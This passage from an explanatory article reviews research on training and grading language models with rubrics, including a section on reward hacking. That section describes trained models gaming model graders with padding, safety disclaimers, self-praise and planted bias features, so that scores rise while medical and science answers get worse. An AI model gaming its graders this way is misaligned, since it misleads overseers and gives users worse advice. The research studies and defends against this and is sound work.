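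One reported explanation is that judging such work takes the same computer skills as doing it. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around the model to notice this. The AI critic may be another cause, because agents revised their work until the critic approved it or the money ran out. This could have made the results more convincing to an AI judge than to a client.

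### Where model graders match experts

GDPval's automated grader came within five percentage points of the agreement between experts, but how impressive such a result is depends on how well the experts agree. Zhao and colleagues' figures for separate questions illustrate this. (The two columns may treat ties differently, so small gaps mean little.)

| Which draft is better on | Two experts agree | Model grader agrees with experts |
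|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 83% | 59% |
| Support for its claims | 56% | 55% |
| Structure | 64% | 60% |
| Suggestions for research | 56% | 62% |
| Overall usefulness | 86% | 61% |

The grader matched the experts on support for claims and on research suggestions, where the experts themselves barely agreed. It fell far short on coverage, though that sounds like the most factual question. A judge of coverage has to know which papers are missing, so a criterion that named them would probably have been easier to apply.

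The stronger cases for using AI models as graders involve work with a correct answer, such as the JudgeBench problems, or work that is clearly good or bad, as in the Colombian study. A capable model can probably be trusted to apply a criterion such as "Calculates the value per share correctly from its own assumptions". It is less likely to agree with an expert on whether a reason for 3 per cent growth is good.

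Examples can help with that kind of judgement. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B earlier comparisons of similar drafts, the experts' verdicts on them, and research ideas from human-written reviews. The correlation between its ranking of writers and the experts' rose from 0.47 to 0.79 for overall usefulness, and from 0.43 to 0.84 for research suggestions. They consider this comparable to the consistency between experts. Examples chosen at random helped less. The researchers warn that a grader taught this way may favour fashionable topics and familiar styles.

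A kettle manufacturer could give an AI grader its past advertisements along with its creative director's verdicts, including rejections she could not explain. She would have to keep adding verdicts on copy written by new AI models, because the Remote Labor Index's automated judge agreed with human graders on the models used to adjust it but overrated later ones.

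## Experiments in which rubric training improved models

A model grader that makes many mistakes can still be useful in training, because thousands of small adjustments can improve a model if better answers usually get higher scores. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups reported large gains from rubric training, mostly in medicine and science. The gains tend to be smaller when measured with an answer key instead of another rubric.

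### One round with four memos

Suppose a developer uses the pump company rubric to train a model to write valuation memos. The model writes four memos, and a model grader judges each one on the six criteria to give it a rubric score.

A widely used training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

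In this invented group, the average is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.197.

| Memo | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every criterion | 1.00 | +0.30 | +1.52 |
| Out-of-date debt figure | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| No reason for growth rate, no second discount rate | 0.65 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Discount rate not stated, wrong sum, no second discount rate | 0.45 | −0.25 | −1.27 |

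The training software makes the wording of the first memo more probable and the wording of the last two less probable, in proportion to each memo's advantage. The memo with the old debt figure has no effect because its score is exactly average.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) explains that every word in a memo gets the same advantage. If a low-scoring memo gives a good reason for its growth rate, the training update makes that reason less probable along with the memo's mistakes. Over many rounds, such accidents should mostly cancel out, since memos with good reasons score higher on average.

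The scoring rule matters too. If the developer gave credit only for meeting every criterion, the scores would be 1, 0, 0 and 0. The three imperfect memos would then all have an advantage of −0.58, although one is much worse than the others. A group in which every memo fails would teach the model nothing, because no score would differ from the average. If the model has a chance *p* of writing a perfect memo and writes *G* memos, the chance that all of them pass or all of them fail is

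*p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ

With *p* = 0.1 and eight memos, 43 per cent of groups would be wasted. Partial credit avoids much of this waste by giving slightly better memos higher scores than bad ones.

### Turning reference answers into rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. Each question came with a reference answer by an expert or a stronger model. GPT-4o or o3-mini, rather than paid experts, turned that answer into a rubric with 7.5 criteria on average.

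One question was how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man in the first four hours to treat dangerously acidic blood. The reference answer gave 780 milliequivalents as the calculated full correction but recommended about 150, because correcting too quickly is risky. The resulting rubric gave the most weight to using the right formula and recommending about 150.

This method uses expert knowledge without making experts write criteria, but faults in the source material can carry over into the rubric. One chemistry question contained the word "immulcifiers", presumably meaning emulsifiers. The reference answer was one sentence about boric acid and did not mention emulsifiers. The rubric still gave heavy weight to explaining how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, so the model that wrote the rubric had supplied most of the content.

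Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of using the criteria. In one, the grader judged each criterion separately and a program added up the weights of those the answer met. In the other, the grader read all the criteria and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. Training on the single mark produced better models overall, which fits RAND's finding that graders do better when they see the whole rubric. But the developer can't see from a single mark which criteria an answer failed.

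In relative terms, training with the single mark beat training with a grader that had no rubric by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, the benchmark of health conversations, and by 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. It did only slightly better than training with a grader that compared answers with the reference. A further experiment separates the effects, using about 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing.

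| What guided the grader during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Doctors' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12.

Doctors wrote HealthBench's criteria, but in the main experiment GPT-4o-mini applied them, and it had also been the grader in training. A model that had learned what GPT-4o-mini overrates would therefore get inflated scores. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence that training improved the model, because that benchmark has an answer key.

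Removing each criterion's importance label did not hurt performance (38.8 per cent without the labels, 37.2 with them). This agrees with Dawes's finding that precise weights matter little. However, the training lasted only 300 steps, and wrong weights could do more damage over a longer run.

### RubricHub's 110,000 rubrics

For *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several universities used models to write rubrics for about 110,000 requests. Several leading models, given a sample answer, proposed criteria, and a further step merged their lists. A model then compared two excellent answers and added criteria to distinguish exceptional answers from excellent ones, so that strong answers would not all score near 1.0.

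The researchers trained Qwen3-14B in two stages. In the first, GPT-5.1 wrote six answers to each of many requests, and Qwen learned to imitate the one with the highest rubric score if that score was above 0.6. The second stage was rubric training. The table also shows the version that Alibaba, Qwen's maker, had trained to follow instructions.

| Test | Before | Imitation only | Rubric training only | Both | Alibaba's version |
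|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 22.8 | 44.4 | 66.2 | 69.3 | 46.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 38.8 | 45.8 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 51.1 |
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 49.5 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 85.6 |
| Creative writing | 36.0 | 66.9 | 62.9 | 70.4 | 64.6 |

The final HealthBench score was higher than the 67.2 of GPT-5, a much larger model. But the 46-point rise overstates the benefit, because the original model had not been trained to answer requests. The final model scored about 23 points higher than Alibaba's version on HealthBench, where a model grader applies the doctors' criteria. It scored about 7 points higher on each of GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, and IFEval, where a program checks the answers.

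The creative-writing result, also from a model grader, is the most relevant to advertising. Most of the gain came from imitating GPT-5.1, and rubric training then added only 3.5 points, compared with 25 on HealthBench. A developer who wants better copy might therefore benefit from collecting good examples before developing criteria. However, the smaller Qwen3-4B gained about equally from imitation and rubric training.

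Better rubrics seem to train better models. Li and colleagues kept the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* but had stronger models rewrite the rubrics, and the trained model's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. The use of stronger models may explain much of the rise. In another comparison, training with rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in one attempt led to a score of 60.9, and using the full procedure to write them raised the score only to 66.2.

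Adding penalties for faults lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to graders' poor accuracy at spotting faults. If they are right, criteria that require the absence of a fault, such as "Makes no claim that the accounts contradict", may be hard to train on, although an investor might care about them most.

### An experiment from an investment company

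Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to rewrite questions as search queries, so that a search system would find the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained why some worked better than others. The researchers turned these explanations into a rubric of four weighted criteria, such as keeping the original meaning and important names. The reward combined the rubric score with an automatic check of whether the search had found the answer.

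| Training reward | Answer found in the top three passages |
|---|---|
| No rewriting at all | 71.9% |
| Pass or fail on finding the answer | 68.0% |
| Graded score for finding the answer | 71.9% |
| Graded score plus the experts' rubric | 74.0% |

The paper's headline gain from rubric training, up to 6 per cent, is relative to pass-or-fail training, which did worse than using unrewritten questions. The gain over unrewritten questions is about 2 percentage points, measured by a program that looked for the known answer in the passages. Two model graders that had no part in the training also rated the final answers slightly higher, so the gain is probably real.

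It provides little evidence about finance, however, because the questions came from Natural Questions, a public collection of general-knowledge questions, and the search system did not use financial documents.

### Do expert-written rubrics train better models?

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, doctors' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model wrote from reference answers, even though doctors had also written the test criteria. Another group at the same company, Scale AI, seemed to find that human-written rubrics did better. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained some models with human-written rubrics and others with rubrics by o3-mini, using the same requests.

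| Test | Human-written rubrics | Model-written rubrics | How the test is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 61.0 | 58.8 | Model grader with human-written rubrics |
| Science and mathematics requests | 39.2 | 37.1 | Model grader with human-written rubrics |
| AlpacaEval | 46.4 | 39.5 | Model grader picks the better answer |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 28.0 | 28.2 | Same, with an adjustment |
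| Arena-Hard | 52.4 | 51.5 | Model grader picks the better answer |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.2 | 36.6 | Answer key |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.9 | 79.2 | Answer key |

Training with human-written rubrics gave better results on seven of nine measures (including two not shown here). But the large lead on AlpacaEval disappears after the correction for length, so the model may mainly have learned to write longer answers. Scores on the tests with answer keys are almost the same. The clearest remaining advantage is on tests that use rubrics from the same project as the training rubrics, where one would expect an advantage even if human-written rubrics were no better in general. Scale AI sells expert-written data, so it has a financial interest in the result.

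Expert knowledge seems to matter more than who writes the criteria. A developer could pay an analyst to write an excellent memo and have a model derive the rubric from it. But the model might present her judgements, such as an estimate of 3 per cent growth, as facts in the rubric.

Rezaei and colleagues got their best results by combining human-written rubrics with criteria written by a model. During training, o3-mini compared the current model's answers with those of an earlier version and added about eight criteria to each rubric. This raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 28.0 to between 30 and 32, and GPQA-Diamond from 36.2 to about 38. The added criteria often covered things the original rubrics had left out, such as whether advice was practical or an answer listed too much. Revising a rubric after seeing answers therefore seems to make it more complete, as Sadler's complaint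 about criteria that teachers fix in advance would suggest.

### Do specific rubrics beat general ones?

Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same four general criteria for every question: the answer should be correct, complete, concise and helpful. Models trained with these criteria did worse than models trained with criteria written for each question. *RubricRAG* (2026) similarly found that, in grading, human-written criteria for a particular question separated good answers from bad ones better than general criteria did.

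Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea with a different training method in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. A model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions and used it to score two answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to prefer the higher-scoring answer. This raised its score on InFoBench, which measures how many of an instruction's requirements an answer meets, from 78.1 to 84.1. Training on scores for four general qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, raised it only to 80.0.

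Checklists were the only method that improved results on all five outside tests, but they were not always the best. On AlpacaEval, the model trained with checklists scored 36.2, while the one trained with a reward model based on preferences between answers scored 44.8. A preference model may capture general appeal that a list of requirements misses, which could matter for an advertisement.

General criteria are still useful as a supplement. After some models began to write overviews of an answer instead of the answer, Viswanathan and colleagues added a general criterion to every checklist, requiring a direct answer without irrelevant material.

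*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) compared general guidelines with specific criteria for research plans. A small model met 12.0 per cent of the requirements before training, 20.9 per cent after training on the general guidelines, 19.8 per cent after training on the specific criteria and 29.7 per cent after training on both. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the plans on both kinds of requirement, so a model trained on only one kind was at a disadvantage.

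### Do the gains carry over?

The main experiment by Goel and colleagues provides the best evidence from human judges. They used a model to extract research goals and rubrics from published papers, then trained Qwen3-30B to write plans for those goals. An untrained copy of Qwen3-30B graded the plans. Then 25 machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals, with three experts judging each pair.

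The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70 per cent of the time, and their average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. But they preferred the untrained model's plans for clarity and feasibility. They judged 84 per cent of the model-written criteria to be necessary for a good plan.

A research plan resembles a valuation memo more closely than a multiple-choice answer does, because the writer has to justify choices that nobody can check yet. But the experts judged only the written plans, which nobody carried out.

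Goel and colleagues also found that training on medical papers improved plans for machine-learning research by a relative 15 per cent. Three AI models measured this gain, and their majority verdict agreed only weakly with the experts (kappa of about 0.30). The evidence that planning skill carries over between fields is therefore weaker than the evidence that the plans improved.

Gains are usually smaller on tests scored against an answer key. When Rezaei and colleagues trained a model on human-written science and mathematics rubrics, its score on similar rubrics rose from 33.6 to 39.2. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, rose from 34.7 to 36.2, or about three more correct answers out of 198. Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei trained a model to answer questions about images, using programs to check the rubric criteria where possible (*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric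 Rewards*, 2026). Across 15 public tests, mostly with checkable answers, rubric training beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data.

A model might improve more on rubrics than on multiple-choice tests because rubrics give credit for thorough explanations, which those tests don't measure, or because the model has learned to exploit the grader. The experts preferred the trained model's research plans, which suggests that at least some of the extra gain is real.

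### Mostly medicine and science

None of these rubric-training experiments reports a separate result for financial analysis or advertising copy. Medicine and science make up all the training data for the main experiments in *Rubrics as Rewards* and 54 per cent of RubricHub. Writing makes up another 16 per cent of RubricHub, and finance is not one of its five fields. Rezaei and colleagues' expert requests cover physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. Goel and colleagues included papers on economics and quantitative finance, but they trained models to plan studies, which is a different job from valuing a company. Meta trained its advertising model, AdLlama, on clicks rather than a rubric.

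AI developers may know more about rubric training than they publish. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites technical reports from DeepSeek, which describes using rubrics for tasks that are hard to verify, and from the developers of GLM-5, who list creativity and expressiveness among their criteria for chat and role-play. These reports give few details. Shan and Shao also warn that published gains are hard to compare because researchers use different starting models, tests and training methods.

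Suitable finance rubrics are becoming easier to produce. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had experts write general guidance once, including rules about evidence and calculations. For each new question, one AI agent researches the expected figures as of a fixed date, and an agent from a different model family reopens the sources and recalculates the figures. On three finance benchmarks, scores from these rubrics tracked scores from experts' rubrics about as closely as the best competing method's scores did. Lee and colleagues used the rubrics only to evaluate models, so it is still unknown whether training on them would produce better financial analysis.

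## Experiments in which rubric training made answers worse

In 2026, several research groups trained models on rubrics and had other graders judge their answers, to test whether rubric training teaches models to exploit their graders. In some of these experiments, the rubric score kept rising while the answers got worse.

The most detailed study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, Scale AI, 2026), distinguishes two failures. A grader can credit criteria that an answer does not meet, or it can correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important.

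### Credit for criteria that answers did not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical requests and, separately, on about 19,800 science requests, using rubrics from RubricHub. They did each training run twice, once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers, but their scores had no effect on training.

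Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of these three reference graders on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 per cent in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit:

wrongly credited share = weight of new credits that all three reference graders reject / weight of all new credits

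| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, about two-thirds of the model's apparent improvement was grader error. The grader had wrongly credited only about 10 per cent of medical criteria before training, so testing it then would not have predicted this. Training makes the model more likely to use any wording that earns credit, including wording that earns it by mistake. The share of grader error rose by about as much in models two and four times as large.

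On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader improved from 21.4 before training to 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader finished at 31.6. Training with the weak grader improved the model overall, but training past step 200 made it worse. The training score kept rising during this decline, so it did not show it.

The researchers used AI models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. The examples here are invented.

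| Mistake | Share | Example from a valuation memo |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the value at 7 and 9 per cent, and the memo gives only 9 |
| The grader infers something the answer never states | 34.6% | The memo gives a debt figure without a source, and the grader assumes it came from the latest accounts |
| The answer is on the right topic but does not make the required point | 29.4% | The criterion asks how inflation affects the growth rate, and the memo says that inflation matters to pump makers |

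GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria should prevent many mistakes of the first type, although RAND found that splitting criteria made grading worse overall.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without paying for better graders. The model writes answers with access to the rubric, and they then measure the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. As the model learns to write such answers without the rubric, the gap between the probabilities it assigns with and without it shrinks. In each of the four runs, a measure based on this gap had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the reference graders' scores and peaked within 100 steps of them.

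### Biases planted on purpose

A real grader has many faults at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one known fault at a time. One grader scored each answer against its rubric, and another checked for a feature with no bearing on quality:

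reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature appears, 0 if not)

The experiment tested four features on two sets of requests, with Qwen3-4B trained separately for each of the eight combinations. In six of them, the model learned to produce the feature while its rubric score levelled off or fell.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Step when hacking began, medical requests | Step when hacking began, instruction-following requests |
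|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | 68 | Did not begin |
| Certain words | 91 | 116 |
| A particular format | Did not begin | 301 |
| Praise for the answer itself | 460 | 478 |

The model learned to use a feature sooner if the feature had tended to appear in good answers early in training. The odds of self-praise appearing in a successful early answer were about half the odds of it appearing in an unsuccessful one, and the model took longest to learn it. Self-praise also did the most damage once learned. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, a model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, and the self-praising model scored 36.1.

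A general test could fail to reveal the problem. On Arena-Hard, where an AI model picks the better of two answers, the model that had learned self-praise from instruction-following requests scored 10.5, up from 10.3 before training. But an AI agent that compared early and late answers in the training logs, without access to the unbiased scores, detected the hacking in all six runs. Its estimates of when the hacking started were off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that judged each step separately detected the hacking in only three of the six runs.

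The bonus was large, given that the researchers counted any answer scoring above 0.5 on the rubric as a success. Ordinary graders probably have weaker biases, so a model might take longer to find them. But the runs with and without a planted bias differed only in that bias, so this study is better evidence of cause and effect than Mahmoud and colleagues' observations of existing graders.

### The same answers judged without the rubric

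The second failure remained even with the strong grader. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference graders compare answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those from the untrained model. With the rubric, the graders chose the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of requests, but without it they chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent.

The graders working without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

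| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Brevity | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers did tell these graders to count false claims and to rate a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. Those instructions are sensible for medical advice, but following them meant penalising the fault that training had introduced, so other instructions might have produced a smaller reversal.

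Using the strong grader in training reduced the harm. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and by 0.31 with the strong one. Even the science model trained with the strong grader, which had the smallest drop, won only 37.6 per cent of its comparisons with the untrained model.

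### Ninety per cent of the weight on including things

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause was what the rubrics rewarded. They had an AI model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Presence criteria carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Absence criteria, which include checks that the answer's statements are true, carried 8.6 per cent. The table shows how often the model's answers met each kind.

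| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists required items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Leaves out something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
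| Makes correct statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, which a model can add to any answer without knowing any medicine. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Answers that met more presence criteria on a given request tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. The number of errors therefore seems to have grown mainly because the answers made more claims.

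An expert can much more easily list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. Adding more criteria that check for the absence of faults may not be enough, since penalizing faults made RubricHub's model worse.

The evidence for this cause is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train models on rubrics with different shares of absence criteria. They also ran each combination of grader and field only once. Their three reference graders were AI models, and were not clearly better judges than GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training grader. On a separate set of answers, they matched experts' verdicts on single criteria about as well as it did. No doctor compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's.

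The study covers only medicine and science, and rubric training does not always make answers worse. Human experts preferred the research plans from the model that Goel and colleagues trained with rubrics.

### How easy criteria pay for an essential one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), published in September, puts much of the blame on adding up the criteria. One of its rubrics is for a user who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. It has 32 criteria worth 233 points, including these three:

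| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Lists urgent warning signs | 10 |
| States that the pain followed a car accident | 8 |
| Describes whiplash or muscle strain as common after collisions | 7 |

Suppose one answer lists the warning signs, and another instead repeats what the user said and names a common injury. If the answers are otherwise equal, the second scores 5 points more, even though a user who is bleeding internally would need the warning signs.

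The researchers found this weakness before training the model. They edited its answers to 300 medical requests and recorded how the reward, scored from 0 to 100, changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from rewording an answer without altering its meaning.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that doctors had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the fall came in the first 50 of 300 steps, when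 appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9.

One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model's 10,890-character reply met neither of the doctors' two criteria, one of which was not to bury a referral in a long answer.

The size of the fall depends on the grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave these scores, agrees with doctors almost as well as they agree with one another. When a model from the same family as the training grader did the scoring, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points. Two graders from different families also compared answers without a rubric, and both preferred the untrained medical model. In science, one preferred the untrained model in 90 per cent of decided comparisons and the other in 1 per cent.

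### Making criteria hold together

The researchers tested whether adding up points for separate criteria caused the problem by keeping the criteria's wording and changing only how they combined them. They put related criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in that group. In the car accident rubric, the group for recognising the emergency was worth 59 of the 233 points. An answer that failed one criterion in that group and met all the others would score (233 − 59) / 233 = 0.75. Under the old method, an answer that missed only the warning signs would have scored 0.96.

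Grouping makes isolated easy points less valuable. Take four criteria of equal weight *w*, and suppose the model becomes 10 percentage points more likely to meet one of them. Adding up the criteria raises the expected reward by 0.1*w*. If the four form a group and the model meets them independently, the gain is

0.1 × 4*w* × (chance of meeting the other three)

The gain is 0.05*w* if the model meets each of the other criteria half the time, and 0.29*w* if it meets each 90 per cent of the time. The gain is therefore largest when the model completes a group it has nearly finished.

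The researchers' full method also rewrites each group as a paragraph and adds a clause stating what makes an answer fail, such as presenting an emergency as non-urgent.

| Medical model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups rewritten, with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
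| Criteria added up, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria added up, with triple weight on critical ones | 25.3 | 32.0 |

Shortening the answers or giving critical criteria more weight hardly helped, so how criteria are combined matters. A single mark for the whole list did about as well as the full method, which agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that such marks produced better models. But grouping alone recovered only a third of the lost appropriateness, and the full method recovered less than two-fifths. In science, regrouping the criteria without rewording them recovered little. Missing criteria, the cause Mahmoud and colleagues proposed, could explain much of the remaining loss.

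Adding one general criterion to every rubric also helped. The criterion required the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking, and it raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 when criterion scores were added up and from 36.8 to 43.1 with the full method. It closely resembles what the appropriateness test measures, so the gain may not reflect a general improvement.

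The best medical result came from a model trained without a reward. It learned by imitating RubricHub's sample answers, each the highest-scoring of six drafts. It scored 66.3 on appropriateness and about as well on HealthBench as the full grouping method. It lost about 5 points on each of two multiple-choice tests, and it had the advantage of copying a much stronger model. Still, the same kind of rubric did less harm when researchers used it to choose drafts for the model to imitate than when they used it as a reward.

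### Leaving out criteria at random

Another weakness is that a rubric rewards the same things at every training step. A model that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary might always earn points for good organisation, whatever the summary says. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore leave out a random selection of criteria at each step. They leave out the same criteria for all answers to the same request, so the scores remain comparable.

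They trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and checked them every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. The table gives Claude's scores for the largest model, Qwen3-8B. The peak is the model's best score, and the late average covers steps 400 to 600.

| Training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
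| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% left out | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% left out | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Randomly leaving out half the criteria raised the average score late in training by about 2 points in medicine and 7 in science, but it only slowed the decline. In science, the model still lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600, compared with 21.5 with all criteria. Stopping the run with all criteria at its peak would have preserved a score of 67.5, about 10 points above the late average with half the criteria left out. A developer who can get occasional checks from a better grader should therefore probably try those before leaving out criteria.

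Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50 per cent chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by leaving out similar criteria together. Leaving out 60 per cent of the criteria gave slightly worse results than leaving out none, presumably because too few remained to cover what mattered. They ran each setting only once, and AI models did all the grading.

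### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for gaps in a rubric before a model learns to exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one AI model write a bad answer that meets every criterion. Another model confirms that the answer has a serious fault, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the original rubric checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia passes.

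The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The better answer scored higher 70.1 per cent of the time (counting ties as half) with unrepaired rubrics, 77.1 per cent with repaired ones and 74.0 per cent with the best rival method. Accuracy fell to 71.7 per cent when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing an actual bad answer. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer, so most of the improvement came from better criteria.

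The researchers then trained three small models on 2,000 requests. Models trained on repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with models trained on other AI-written rubrics. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval rose from 28.9 to 30.2 with unrepaired rubrics and to 33.6 with repaired ones. This is only indirect evidence that repair prevents reward hacking, because the published results do not show how quality changed during training.

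The method could find some gaps in the kettle rubric. An attacking model might write an advertisement that meets all six criteria but uses a rival's slogan, and the rubric would then be changed to forbid copying. The method is less likely to detect a stale joke, because another AI model has to recognise the fault.

### Rubrics tuned to favour expert writing

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Meta studied graders that prefer AI writing. They removed a section, such as the introduction, from well-regarded research papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements. Both models also served as graders. They chose the AI version over the published one in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of cases, depending on the writer and grader, when asked only which was better, and in every case when given an ordinary AI-written rubric.

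The ordinary rubrics listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so an AI draft could score well by cramming the whole paper into one section, and the human author lost points for leaving out details that belonged in other sections. In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues found the same bias towards criteria that check whether something is present.

Li and colleagues repeatedly revised the instructions that an AI model follows when it writes rubrics, instead of writing new criteria by hand. After each round, another model received the cases where the rubrics had scored AI text above expert text and proposed a change to the instructions. On papers that the revisions had not used, expert sections scored 4.2 points below AI sections at first and 2.76 points above them after five rounds. The revised rubrics rewarded selection and economy more than coverage.

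This test used only 52 sections from 13 papers. The researchers tuned the rubrics without new human judgements by assuming that the published section was always better. The final rubrics might therefore reward features that merely distinguish these authors from one AI model, although the researchers instructed the revising model to avoid superficial signs. Li and colleagues report large gains from training on such rubrics, for stories and Wikipedia articles as well as papers. To be confident that the writing improved, a developer would want readers to compare the results without knowing which text is which.

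### What might happen to the memo and the advertisement

None of these experiments trained a model on valuation memos or advertisements, so what follows is inference. Rubric training seems more likely to make memos worse than advertisements, because memos have no length limit and an expert can easily think of more things for them to mention.

Suppose an expert adds a criterion worth 5 points for noticing that the pump company's contract with its biggest customer is about to expire. She also adds ten criteria worth 2 points each for discussing subjects such as steel prices, currencies and competitors. One memo mentions the contract's expiry and discusses four of the subjects, while another omits the expiry but discusses all ten. The table shows four ways of scoring the memos on these 25 points.

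| Memo | Criteria added up | The ten subjects form one group | The contract and the first memo's four subjects form one group, the other six another | Zero for missing the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
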